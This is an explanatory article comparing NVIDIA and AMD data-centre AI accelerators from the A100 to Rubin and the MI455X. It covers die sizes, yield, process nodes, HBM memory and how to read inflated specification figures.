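# Data-centre AI accelerators from A100 to B200: die size, process node, memory capacity and stack count

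## What is inside an AI accelerator and how the generations compare

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). Most accelerators in AI data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first made for drawing images. Two American companies, NVIDIA and AMD, design the best-known ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processor silicon for both. Between 2020 and 2025, accelerators came to use more pieces of processor silicon and more memory. NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 had one piece of processor silicon with 40 GB of memory next to it. The B200, announced in 2024, has two pieces and up to 192 GB. AMD reached similar totals with many small pieces of silicon.

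### The parts of the package

A GPU, as sold, is a package of processor silicon and memory on a common base. "Accelerator" means the whole package, so figures per accelerator include everything in it.

Each piece of silicon in the package is a die. The manufacturer prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the wafer into dies. The lithography machine that does the printing can expose at most 26 by 33 mm at once, so an ordinary die cannot exceed 858 square mm, a ceiling called the reticle limit. The A100's die, at 826 square mm, was already close to this limit, which is why later packages hold several dies. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as N7, 4N or N3P that does not measure any length on the chip. Newer nodes generally fit more transistors (the tiny switches that make up a circuit) into each square millimetre.

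The memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which consists of memory dies stacked vertically. Several stacks sit beside the processor, and an interposer, a layer of very fine wiring underneath, connects them to it. TSMC's process for assembling these parts is called CoWoS. The wiring has to be fine because each stack, up to the HBM3E generation, has 1,024 data lines. Bandwidth, the amount of data that can move per second, is the number of lines times the speed of each. According to *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* (Smith, 2024), the B200 has eight stacks with 8,192 lines in total, each carrying 8 gigabits per second, for a bandwidth of about 8 terabytes per second (TB/s).

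A working product may have part of its silicon switched off. The full design behind the A100 has 128 arithmetic blocks and room for six HBM stacks, but NVIDIA (2020) specified the product with 108 blocks and five stacks. A stack count therefore means the number of stacks in use. Selling dies with some blocks disabled raises the yield, the share of dies that work well enough to sell. AMD gives yield as one reason that each compute die in its 2025 MI355X uses 32 of its 36 compute units.

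### From memory to arithmetic and back

Suppose an A100 has to multiply a table of weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, by a table of inputs. Memory controllers on the processor die read the weights from HBM across the interposer, at up to 1.555 TB/s, into the L2 cache, 40 MB of fast memory that the whole die shares. The weights then go to one of the 108 arithmetic blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. Each block has its own 192 KB of faster memory, a set of registers (the small stores that feed the arithmetic directly) and four Tensor Cores, the units that multiply small matrices. The results return by the same route, reaching HBM only if the caches have no room or another step needs them later.

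The A100 needs caches because its Tensor Cores can process numbers much faster than its memory can supply them. At 1.555 TB/s, the memory can supply about 0.78 trillion 16-bit numbers a second, while the Tensor Cores can do 312 trillion operations a second on numbers of that size. To keep the Tensor Cores busy, the chip has to use each number from HBM in about 400 operations before discarding it. Matrix multiplication allows this reuse as long as the pieces of the matrices fit in the caches.

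In a package with several dies the route is longer. AMD's MI355X has eight compute dies on top of two larger dies, which contain the memory controllers and a 256 MB cache. A weight goes from HBM through the cache in a lower die to a compute die, where it passes through two more levels of on-chip memory to reach the arithmetic units. If the weight is stored on the opposite side of the package from the compute die that needs it, it must also cross the 5.5 TB/s link between the two lower dies. AMD lets customers split the memory into halves so that most traffic stays on one side. In the B200, the link between the two processor dies runs at 10 TB/s, which Smith presumes is the sum of both directions. If so, each die can read from the other at 5 TB/s, slightly more than the 4 TB/s that the other die's four memory stacks can supply. Software could then treat the pair as one processor, at least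 as far as memory speed goes.

### Number formats and peak speed

A number format sets how many bits each number uses. According to the research group Epoch AI, formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computation, and developers have been moving to shorter ones. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4, so an FP4 number can take only 16 values. To make such a coarse format usable, NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, gives every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor. This adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits, so NVIDIA puts the memory saving over FP8 at about 1.8 times rather than 2.

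Peak FLOP/s is the highest number of arithmetic operations per second that a chip can do in a stated format. Designers calculate it from the number of units and the clock speed. In BF16 each of the A100's 108 blocks does 1,024 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick, each step counts as two operations, and the clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second:

108 × 1,024 × 2 × 1.41 billion ≈ 312 trillion operations per second, or 312 teraFLOP/s.

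A thousand teraFLOP/s make one petaFLOP/s. Halving the number of bits per value usually doubles the peak speed. The B200 peaks at 2.25 petaFLOP/s in BF16, 4.5 in FP8 and 9 in FP4, so a speed is hard to interpret without its number format. Real programs fall short of the peak. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), AMD reported a measured 20 petaFLOP/s in FP4 for its MI455X, whose peak is 40.

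### The generations side by side

The year is that of announcement or launch, and "est." marks an estimate. Transistor counts leave out the memory stacks.

| Accelerator | Year | Compute node | Compute dies and area (mm²) | Transistors (billion) | HBM type | Stacks in use | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NVIDIA** | | | | | | | | | |
| A100 40 GB | 2020 | N7 | 1 × 826 | 54.2 | HBM2 | 5 | 40 | 1.56 | 400 |
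| A100 80 GB | 2020 | N7 | 1 × 826 | 54.2 | HBM2E | 5 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4N | 1 × 814 | 80 | HBM3 | 5 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| H200 | 2023 | 4N | 1 × 814 | 80 | HBM3E | 6 | 141 | 4.8 | 700 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4NP | 2 × over 800 (est.) | 208 | HBM3E | 8 | up to 192 | 8 | 1,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | 4NP | 2 × over 800 (est.) | 208 | HBM3E | 8 | up to 288 | 8 | 1,400 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm class | 2, area not published | 336 | HBM4 | 8 | 288 | 19.2 | not listed |
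| **AMD** | | | | | | | | | |
| MI100 | 2020 | N7 | 1 × 750 (est.) | 25.6 | HBM2 | 4 | 32 | 1.2 | 300 |
| MI250X | 2021 | N6 | 2 × 724 (est.) | 58 | HBM2E | 8 | 128 | 3.2 | 500 |
| MI300X | 2023 | N5 | 8 × 115 (est.) | 153 | HBM3 | 8 | 192 | 5.3 | 750 |
| MI325X | 2024 | N5 | 8 × 115 (est.) | 153 | HBM3E | 8 | 256 | 6 | 1,000 |
| MI355X | 2025 | N3P | 8 × 115 (est.) | 185 | HBM3E | 8 | 288 | 8 | 1,400 |
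| MI455X | 2026 | N2 | 8, area not published | 320 | HBM4 | 12 | 432 | 23.3 | over 2,000 (est.) |

Most of the NVIDIA figures come from NVIDIA's articles and product pages, and the H100's die area and the details of the 80 GB A100 come from Smith. The last two AMD rows follow AMD's specification page for the MI355X and its page for the MI455X. The table uses commonly quoted specifications for the MI100, MI250X and MI300X, and for the MI325X's transistor count and power, so exact values for these are best checked against AMD's data sheets.

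Some of the die areas are estimates. NVIDIA calls the Blackwell dies in the B200 and B300 "reticle-limited" but gives no area, and "over 800" is Smith's inference from a similar description. AMD said only that the MI355X's compute dies are similar in size to those of the previous generation, so the 115 in that row is the estimate for the MI300X. The areas also cover different parts of the chip. NVIDIA's big dies hold the arithmetic units, the main cache and the memory controllers. Since the MI300X, AMD has put the controllers and the largest cache on separate dies, usually on an older node. The area column leaves out these dies, but the transistor total includes them. In the MI455X, AMD makes the eight compute dies on N2 and the others on N3. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* describes four compute dies on top of each of two cache dies, with six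 HBM4 stacks attached to each cache die.

Power is the least settled specification for 2026. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) estimates more than 2 kW per GPU, based on a 72-GPU rack that draws upwards of 245 kW, most of it for the GPUs. NVIDIA's figure for Rubin is 40,000 GPUs in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW per GPU including its share of the site's other power use.

### Reading a specification sheet

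Sparsity is the most common source of inflated speed figures. NVIDIA's Tensor Cores can skip zeros, so if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the hardware processes only the other two and finishes in half the time. NVIDIA therefore lists the A100 at 624 teraFLOP/s in BF16 with sparsity and 312 on ordinary, or dense, data. To get the higher speed, developers have to train the model, set half its weights to zero in the required pattern and then train the rest a little more. NVIDIA reported virtually no loss of accuracy when running dozens of networks prepared this way, but in 2020 it still described using sparsity during training as a research problem.

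Some pages give only the sparse speed. For the DGX B200, a server with eight B200s, NVIDIA lists two FP4 speeds, 144 and 72 petaFLOP/s, but only one FP8 speed, 72 petaFLOP/s, which is sparse. Lenovo Press lists each B200 at 4.5 petaFLOP/s dense and 9 sparse in FP8, so eight of them reach 72 with sparsity.

Rubin shows how much sparse ratings can distort a comparison. NVIDIA rates it at 50 petaFLOP/s for running models in FP4 and 35 for training them, and its footnotes identify the 50 as sparse and the 35 as dense. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes these figures as 5 and 3.5 times Blackwell's. The 3.5 is a fair dense comparison, since the fastest Blackwell of 2024 does 10 petaFLOP/s dense. The 5 compares Rubin's sparse speed with Blackwell's dense speed, and the gain is 2.5 times when both are sparse. Rubin can compress some of a model's intermediate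 results while the model runs, as NVIDIA explains for the attention step of language models, so developers need not prune the weights beforehand. Its sparse figure may therefore be easier to approach than the A100's was. The choice of figure still affects whether Rubin ranks ahead of AMD's MI455X, which does 40 petaFLOP/s dense in FP4.

NVIDIA publishes figures variously per die, GPU, board and rack, which makes totals hard to compare. It advertises Blackwell's 208 billion transistors as 2.6 times the H100's 80 billion, which is true per accelerator, but Blackwell has two dies, so the increase per die is 1.3 times. The GB200 "superchip" contains two Blackwell GPUs and a general-purpose processor, so its 40 petaFLOP/s of sparse FP4 is 20 per GPU. Each of those GPUs is rated at 10 petaFLOP/s of dense FP4 and up to 1,200 W, compared with 9 petaFLOP/s and 1,000 W for the B200.

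NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, a data sheet for a board with eight B200s, lists power for one GPU and speeds for all eight in the same table. Dividing speed by power therefore makes the chip look eight times as efficient as it is. The sheet also lists the speed for FP32, the 32-bit format, as 600 petaFLOP/s. This is almost certainly a misprint for 600 teraFLOP/s, since Lenovo Press lists 75 teraFLOP/s per GPU.

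NVIDIA announced the B200 with up to 192 GB of memory, but systems that use it list less per GPU. The DGX B200 has 1,440 GB for eight GPUs, or 180 GB each. Lenovo Press also lists 180 GB, with a bandwidth of 7.7 TB/s instead of 8 TB/s. NVIDIA's page for the GB200 superchip lists 372 GB for two GPUs, or 186 GB each, which SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* calls the usable memory. Planning an eight-GPU server around 192 GB per GPU instead of 180 GB would overestimate its total memory by 96 GB, which is more than an H100 has.

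The B300 also has less usable memory than advertised. Its advertised capacity is 288 GB, but NVIDIA gives a rack of 72 about 20 TB, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts the usable memory at 278 GB per GPU. When one B300 is split between two users, NVIDIA gives each user's share as 140 GB. The H200 has six 24 GB stacks, or 144 GB in total, but NVIDIA sells it as 141 GB. Rubin's rack total does work out to 288 GB per GPU, but NVIDIA still gives its bandwidth as up to 22 TB/s in the architecture article and as 19.2 TB/s on the product page.

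### New designs and memory refreshes

Some products in the table are new processors, and others are existing processors with better memory. NVIDIA has released a new design about every two years: the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022, the B200 in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. AMD's new designs are the MI100, MI250X, MI300X, MI355X and MI455X.

The refreshes are these:

- **A100 80 GB.** NVIDIA kept the die and the five stacks and doubled the capacity of each stack.
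- **H200.** This is the H100's processor with a sixth stack and newer memory, which took capacity from 80 to 141 GB and bandwidth from 3.35 to 4.8 TB/s.
- **MI325X.** AMD raised the MI300X's 192 GB to 256 and left the peak speed at 2.6 petaFLOP/s in FP8.
- **B300.** NVIDIA raised the B200's 192 GB to 288 with taller stacks, at the same 8 TB/s.

The B300 is a memory-only upgrade for anyone who computes in FP8 or BF16, but not for those who use FP4. When NVIDIA announced it in March 2025, CRN Asia's *In DeepSeek era, Nvidia fixes on Blackwell Ultra's AI money-making potential* (2025) reported 50 percent more FP4 speed along with 50 percent more memory. Dense FP4 speed rose from 10 to 15 petaFLOP/s on the same node and with the same transistor count, while FP8 and BF16 speeds did not change. Part of the trade-off was slower 64-bit arithmetic, which matters to scientific computing but hardly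 at all to AI. The 64-bit speed of a 72-GPU rack fell from 2,880 teraFLOP/s to 100. NVIDIA therefore probably reworked the arithmetic units as well as adding memory.

Refreshes account for most of the growth in NVIDIA's memory capacity, which rose 7.2-fold from the first A100 to Rubin, from 40 to 288 GB. The three refreshes multiplied capacity by 2, 1.76 and 1.5, or about 5.3 together. The remaining factor of 1.36 came from the B200, since the H100 and Rubin each had the same capacity as the product before them. Bandwidth rose about 12-fold over the same products, but most of that growth came from new designs, which contributed a factor of about 6.6, against 1.9 for the refreshes. At AMD, every new design since the MI100 has had more capacity than its predecessor, and the only refresh, the MI325X, contributed a factor of 1.33 to a total rise of 13.5-fold.

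## Die area and the move to several dies

NVIDIA's processor dies were already close to the reticle limit, which caps die size at 858 square mm, before the A100 appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* lists 610 square mm for the P100 of 2016, 815 for its successor, the V100, and 826 for the A100. The A100 has over 2.5 times as many transistors as the V100 on a die only 1.3 percent larger.

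The A100 fills 96 percent of the permitted area and the H100, at 814 square mm, fills 95 percent. Using the rest would have gained very little. Enlarging the whole A100 design in proportion to fill the spare 32 square mm would have added about five arithmetic blocks to the existing 128.

A designer who has filled a die can add transistors by moving to a denser process node or by adding a second die. Blackwell gained little from its node because, as Smith explains, 4NP is only a higher-performing version of the H100's 4N. Most of Blackwell's additional transistors therefore came from the second die.

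### Two dies that work as one GPU

Later estimates of a Blackwell die's area agree fairly well with Smith's. Epoch AI uses about 800 square mm, and TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), based on a B200 from a Supermicro server, describes two dies of nearly reticle size. The two dies total about 1,600 square mm, almost twice the area one exposure can print.

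The 10 TB/s link between the dies, which NVIDIA calls NV-HBI, is more than five times as fast as the 1.8 TB/s connection between a B200 and other GPUs. According to NVIDIA, the two dies share their L2 cache and their memory accesses are fully coherent, so a block on one die always reads the latest value even if a block on the other die wrote it. HPE Community attributes this partly to synchronised memory management units, the circuits that translate a program's memory addresses into physical ones. Programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, can therefore use the package as a single GPU.

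AMD's MI250X of 2021 also had two large dies, but they appeared to software as two GPUs, and programmers had to divide the work between them. The link between the dies is usually quoted at 0.4 TB/s, counting both directions. Each die could read its own memory at 1.6 TB/s but the other die's memory at only 0.2 TB/s, so a program that ignored the boundary would have run very slowly.

The link between the B200's two dies has spare bandwidth even if the software spreads its data evenly over all eight memory stacks. Half the data each die needs is then in memory attached to the other die, so at full memory speed the two dies together put 4 TB/s on the link. The remaining bandwidth is available for traffic between the caches.

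The bandwidth figures support describing the B200 as one GPU, but the delay in crossing between its dies is harder to judge. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) ran a detailed set of small performance tests on the B200, mostly on one die at a time, and left measuring that delay to future work.

The reticle limit also constrains the interposer in CoWoS-S, the older form of CoWoS, because that interposer is a single sheet of silicon under all the dies. The newer form, CoWoS-L, uses small silicon bridges where dies meet, so the package can grow without one large piece of silicon. TechInsights found CoWoS-L in the B200, NVIDIA's first use of a bridge-based package.

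### Defects and yield

Area also determines how many dies come out flawed. Dust particles and printing errors leave defects scattered over a wafer. If they fall at random, with an average of D defects per square cm, a die of area A has A × D defects on average. The chance that it has none is

yield = exp(−A × D).

This is the simplest yield formula, and it counts only perfect dies. The examples use an illustrative 0.1 defects per square cm, since manufacturers rarely publish the real figure. An A100 die covers 8.26 square cm, so it has 0.826 defects on average and a 44 percent chance of having none. A die of 1.15 square cm, the usual estimate for the MI300X's compute dies, has an 89 percent chance of having none. The table gives the share of perfect dies at three defect densities. The last row is a hypothetical die as large as both B200 dies together.

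| Die area (square mm) | 0.05 defects per square cm | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 94% | 89% | 79% |
| 800 | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| 826 | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 1,600 (hypothetical) | 45% | 20% | 4% |

Even if a machine could print a 1,600 square mm die, the B200 would still be better made as two dies. At 0.1 defects per square cm, only a fifth of the 1,600 square mm dies would be free of defects, compared with 45 percent of the 800 square mm ones. Yield also falls much more for large dies when the defect density rises. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 defects per square cm more than halves the yield of an 826 square mm die but lowers that of a 115 square mm die by only about a tenth. New nodes usually have more defects than mature ones, so small dies make it less risky to adopt a new node early.

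Cutting a processor into small dies helps only if the manufacturer tests them before assembly. It can then discard one bad die of 115 square mm and keep its neighbours, whereas a defect in an 826 square mm die puts the whole area at risk. At 0.1 defects per square cm, a manufacturer that kept only perfect dies would have to print 2.3 square mm of silicon for every good square mm of A100, but only 1.1 for the small dies. Each small die has an 89 percent chance of being perfect, so eight assembled without testing would all be perfect about 40 percent of the time, which is no better than one large die of the same total area.

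Real defects tend to cluster, so at the same average density, more of them land on dies that already have a flaw and more dies have none. The formula therefore somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies.

### Selling flawed dies

Many flawed dies can still be used if their defective blocks are switched off, because most of an accelerator's area is copies of the same circuit. At the same assumed density of 0.1 defects per square cm, 36 percent of A100 dies would have exactly one defect, 15 percent two, and 5 percent three or more. If every defect fell inside an arithmetic block, switching off up to three blocks would make nearly all of these dies usable.

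NVIDIA (2020) switched off 20 of the A100's 128 blocks. Defects in circuits that many blocks share are probably one reason the number is so high. The A100 has eight clusters of 16 blocks, and the product uses only seven clusters, with four blocks switched off among them. NVIDIA can therefore sell a die even if a defect has ruined a whole cluster. Tom's Hardware read the low share of enabled blocks as a sign of poor yields on so large a chip, noting that NVIDIA had enabled 95 percent of the V100's blocks. NVIDIA may also have switched off blocks to reduce power consumption.

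| Accelerator | Blocks in the design | Blocks in use | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 128 | 108 | 84% |
| H100, server module | 144 | 132 | 92% |
| H100, plug-in card | 144 | 114 | 79% |
| B200 | 160 | 148 | 93% |
| MI355X | 288 | 256 | 89% |

For AMD's MI355X, the blocks are its compute units, which differ in size and speed from NVIDIA's blocks. Only the last column can be compared between the two companies.

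The same H100 design supplies a server module and a plug-in card. According to NVIDIA, the module uses all eight clusters and 132 of the 144 blocks, so a die that has lost a cluster of 18 blocks does not qualify. Such a die could go into the card instead, which needs only 114 blocks in seven or eight clusters. The card is slower and uses 350 W instead of 700 W. Both products use only 10 of the 12 memory controllers and 50 of the 60 MB of L2 cache, so a defect in either area need not ruin the die.

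HPE Community gives 148 blocks in use for the B200 and NVIDIA gives 160 for the full design, which would mean 12 blocks are switched off across the two dies, an average of six per die. The 148 is less certain than the A100 and H100 figures because the cluster breakdown that HPE Community prints with it multiplies out to only 128. SemiAnalysis uses 160 for the faster GB200 version when comparing it with Rubin, but that may be the count for the full design, not the number in use.

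AMD cites yield and efficient clock speeds as reasons for switching off four of the 36 compute units on each MI355X compute die. Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026) reports that AMD engineer Ramasamy Adaikkalavan gave another reason at a chip conference in February 2026. He said AMD chose 32 because it is a power of two, which makes it easier for software to cut matrices into equal pieces. With a less convenient number, some units sit idle while the last pieces finish. AMD would therefore probably have left some units off even on perfect dies.

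Epoch AI's cost model of the B200 assumes that 40 to 70 percent of the dies are good, most likely 60 percent, based on the yields of large dies on similar nodes. If only perfect dies of 800 square mm count as good, the formula gives about 0.06 defects per square cm for a yield of 60 percent, and 0.045 to 0.115 for the full range. If rescued dies also count, a higher defect density would fit. At the illustrative density of 0.1 defects per square cm, 45 percent of the dies are perfect, and NVIDIA would need to rescue about a quarter of the flawed ones to reach 60 percent. That density is consistent with Epoch AI's range, but Epoch AI's figures do not confirm it.

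### AMD's route from one die to twelve

Like NVIDIA, AMD began with one large die, in the MI100. The MI250X put two large dies side by side. Each was a complete processor with its own share of the memory, which is one reason the MI250X appeared to software as two GPUs.

With the MI300X of 2023, AMD divided the processor by function. Eight small compute dies contain the arithmetic units. They sit on top of four larger I/O (input/output) dies, two on each. The I/O dies hold the memory controllers, the largest cache, the links to other GPUs and the wiring that connects everything. Because the compute dies are on top, they take up no extra room on the interposer.

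This division lets AMD choose a node for each part. Arithmetic circuits gain a lot from a newer node, but cache and the circuits that drive external connections gain much less, and AMD judged that the gain did not justify the expense. For the MI355X, AMD moved the compute dies from N5 to N3P but kept the I/O dies on the older and cheaper N6. Nvidia cannot do this within an H100 or B200 die, because everything on one die is made on the same node.

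AMD also gave the MI355X two I/O dies instead of four. AMD reports that the direct connection between them is about 14 percent faster than the links in the previous design. According to Tom's Hardware, the change also let AMD remove circuits that translated data between the dies' separate clock domains and protocols. AMD used the freed area to widen the data paths, which can then deliver the full memory bandwidth at a lower voltage and clock speed. AMD says this gives 1.3 times more memory bandwidth per watt when reading. It also aimed to cut power in the I/O dies' wiring by about 20 percent, an estimate made before the chip existed.

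The MI455X keeps this layering, with eight compute dies on top of two larger dies that AMD now calls fabric and cache dies. AMD moved the links to other chips from the larger dies to two I/O dies beside them, which brings the total to twelve processor dies.

Each compute die has 32 active processors. XPU.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* also mentions two redundant ones, but it is unclear whether that means two per die or two in each half.

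In the two earlier designs, a compute unit could use the cache in any of the I/O dies. In the MI455X, Chips and Cheese reports, a processor can use only the 96 MB of L2 cache in the die below it, not the other 96 MB. This keeps more traffic on one side of the package, but if both halves need the same weights, each probably has to keep its own copy, and the 192 MB total then holds only 96 MB of different data. The total is also smaller than the 256 MB of shared cache in the MI355X's I/O dies, even though AMD moved this layer from N6 to N3P.

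### Total silicon per package

Adding up the processor dies gives the totals below. They leave out the memory stacks and the interposer.

| Accelerator | Processor dies | Total area (square mm) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1 × 826 | 826 |
| H100, H200 | 1 × 814 | 814 |
| B200, B300 | 2 × about 800 | about 1,600 (est.) |
| Rubin | 2 × about 800, plus I/O dies | about 1,600 (est.), plus I/O dies |
| MI100 | 1 × 750 | 750 (est.) |
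| MI250X | 2 × 724 | 1,448 (est.) |
| MI300X | 8 × 110 compute, 4 × about 370 I/O | about 2,360 (est.) |
| MI355X | 8 × 110 compute, 2 I/O | 880, plus I/O dies |
| MI455X | 8 compute, 2 fabric and cache, 2 I/O | not published |

The 110 mm² area for AMD's compute dies comes from the February 2026 talk, in which AMD gave the same figure for the MI300X and the MI355X. Using it instead of the earlier estimate of 115 mm² raises the chance of a perfect die only from 89 to 90 percent. The 370 mm² area for the MI300X's I/O dies is a commonly quoted estimate, and AMD has not published an area for the MI355X's I/O dies.

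A hardware listing titled *AMD Instinct MI355X* gives 1,448 square mm without specifying which dies it covers. The figure cannot be for the compute dies, which total only 880 square mm. It could be for the two I/O dies, since 724 square mm each would fit under the reticle limit and 1,448 is close to the combined area of the MI300X's four I/O dies. In that case the MI355X has about 2,330 square mm of processor silicon. But 1,448 is also exactly the total for the MI250X, so the figure may have been copied from that older product.

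NVIDIA's total processor die area roughly doubled between the A100 and the B200, with nearly all of the increase coming in one step. AMD's tripled between the MI100 and the MI300X. The MI300X has about 1.5 times as much processor silicon as a B200, but over 60 percent of that silicon is on N6, in dies that do no matrix arithmetic. Its eight compute dies together are only about 7 percent larger than one A100 die.

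### Two large dies or many small ones

Data read from memory crosses at most one boundary between processor dies in NVIDIA's B200, but one or two in AMD's MI355X, where the second is the link between the I/O dies. If the software spreads its data evenly over the memory, reading at full speed puts 4 TB/s on that link. If the link's 5.5 TB/s rating counts both directions, reading alone uses nearly three quarters of its capacity, compared with 40 percent for the link between the B200's two dies.

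Moving data between dies uses energy and takes time even when the link is fast enough. AMD says latency, bandwidth and power consumption all improve when customers split the memory so that traffic stays on one side. In the MI355X, AMD halved the number of I/O dies, accepting larger ones to avoid some of the crossings, which is the clearest evidence that these effects matter. The yield penalty was probably tolerable on a mature node like N6.

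The main arguments for small dies are yield and the choice of node. ServeTheHome describes AMD's approach as a bet that bad bonds between dies will cost less than bad dies would. NVIDIA has to place two processor dies correctly in a B200, while AMD has to place ten in an MI355X and twelve in an MI455X, and a faulty bond can waste dies that have already passed their tests. In return, AMD can move its compute dies to a new node early. It used N3P while Blackwell was on 4NP, and it uses N2 while Rubin is on N3P.

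Salvaging flawed dies narrows the yield gap between NVIDIA and AMD. At the 60 percent yield that Epoch AI considers most likely, NVIDIA prints about 1.7 square mm of silicon for each usable square mm, and at 70 percent it prints 1.4. The figure for AMD's compute dies is near 1.0 if their spare units absorb most defects. AMD still has an advantage, but it is much smaller than when only perfect dies are counted, and it applies only to the compute dies. The MI355X's I/O dies are large enough to have yield problems.

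NVIDIA's and AMD's 2026 designs are more alike than their earlier ones. Rubin keeps two dies of about 800 square mm, but SemiAnalysis reports that NVIDIA has moved the I/O circuits into separate small dies, which leaves more of the main dies for arithmetic. AMD did the same with the links to other chips in the MI455X, and it switched from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L, as NVIDIA had done with Blackwell. NVIDIA still does not stack compute dies on top of other processor dies. It had planned a package with four large dies, but HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) mentions unconfirmed reports that the company cancelled it because of technical problems.

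## Manufacturing node and transistor density

The B200 has about twice as much processor silicon as the A100 but 3.8 times as many transistors, because NVIDIA fitted more transistors into each square millimetre. This density depends partly on the process node and partly on how tightly engineers pack a particular design.

### What a new node changes

Transistors on a newer node are smaller and need less electric charge to switch, so a chip can do the same work with less energy or switch faster at the same power. A designer can get some of each benefit but not all of both, because faster switching usually needs a higher voltage, and the energy of each switch rises with the square of the voltage. According to WikiChip's *TSMC Details 5 nm*, TSMC promised that N5 would have 1.84 times the density of N7, with either 15 percent more speed at the same power or 30 percent less power at the same speed.

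At some steps, density has grown faster than the energy per switch has fallen. Suppose a designer fills the same area with N5 logic instead of N7 logic and runs it at the same speed. The area then holds 1.84 times as many transistors, each using 70 percent of the power:

1.84 × 0.70 ≈ 1.29, or 29 percent more power from the same area.

TSMC's advertised gains for later nodes are smaller in density.

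| New node | Compared with | Density | Speed at the same power | Or power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | N7 | 1.84× | +15% | −30% |
| N4P | N5 | 1.06× | +11% | −22% |
| N3E | N5 | 1.6× | +20% | over −30% |
| N3P | N3E | 1.04× | +5% | −5 to −10% |
| N2P | N3E | 1.2× | +18% | −36% |

The N4P row comes from TSMC (2021), the N3E row from TSMC's overview of its processes, the N2P row from TSMC's technology page and the N3P row from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* (2025). The N3P density figure is for a whole chip, and the others are for logic, the circuits that calculate and make decisions. By the same calculation, an area of N3E logic would use up to 12 percent more power than the same area of N5 logic. N4P, N3P and N2P would use less power for the same area than the nodes they are compared with, because their power savings outweigh their smaller density gains. N4P would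 use about 0.83 times as much power as its comparison node (1.06 × 0.78) and N2P about 0.77 times as much (1.2 × 0.64), while N3P would save only a few percent.

The node names in the table are labels rather than physical measurements. Neighbouring transistor gates are 57 nm apart on TSMC's 7 nm node and 90 nm apart on its 16 nm node, according to WikiChip's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging*. If the names were lengths, transistor density would have risen by a factor of 5.2 from 16 nm to 7 nm, but it rose by a factor of about 3.3. Density would likewise have risen 56 percent from N5 to N4, but Kevin Zhang, a TSMC vice-president, put the actual gain at 4 percent, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Preps Cheaper 4nm N4C Process For 2025*.

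4N and 4NP are NVIDIA's own variants of TSMC's 5 nm family, and TSMC publishes no figures for their gains. The nearest public nodes are N5 or N4 for 4N, used in the H100, and N4P for 4NP, used in the B200.

### Density in finished chips

A chip's achieved density is its transistor count divided by its die area. A whole die never reaches the node's peak density, because the peak describes only the most tightly packed logic. SemiWiki puts peak density at about 171 million transistors per square mm for N5, some 80 percent more than for N7. Scaling the N5 figure by TSMC's advertised gains gives rough peaks of 95 million for N7, 181 million for 4NP and 285 million for N3P.

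| Accelerator | Node | Transistors (billion) | Processor area (square mm) | Million per square mm | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | N7 | 54.2 | 826 | 66 | 69% |
| H100 | 4N | 80 | 814 | 98 | 57% |
| B200 | 4NP | 208 | about 1,600 | about 130 | about 72% |
| Rubin | N3P | 336 | about 1,600, plus I/O dies | at most about 210 | at most about 74% |

NVIDIA has not published the B200's die area, so its transistor density is an estimate. Two dies at the full reticle limit would cover 1,716 square mm, and the density would be 121 million transistors per square mm instead of 130 million.

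From the A100 to the H100, density rose 1.5 times, less than TSMC's figure of 1.84. This is normal because a processor also contains memory and analogue circuits, which shrink less than logic. WikiChip reports that TSMC expected N5 to cut the area of a typical phone chip, with 60 percent logic, 30 percent on-chip memory and 10 percent analogue and I/O circuits, by 35 to 40 percent. That equals a density gain of 1.54 to 1.67 times, so the H100's gain was only slightly below the range expected for a mixed chip.

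### Why on-chip memory shrinks so little

Caches and registers consist of SRAM, a type of memory that normally uses six transistors for each bit. James, a contributing editor at Semiconductor Digest, listed the scaling from N7 to N5 as 1.8 times the density for logic, but only a cut to 0.75 of the old area for SRAM and about 0.85 for analogue circuits. These figures account for the whole-chip estimate:

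0.6 ÷ 1.84 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.85 ≈ 0.64, or 36 percent less area.

SRAM has less room to shrink than logic. Chipmakers have shrunk logic partly by rearranging it, for example by using fewer fins (the upright strips of silicon that carry the current) in each transistor and by putting contacts directly over the gates. The densest SRAM cells already use very few fins in a tightly packed, repeating pattern. Smaller transistors also differ more from one another by chance, and a cell with badly matched transistors may lose its stored bit at low voltage.

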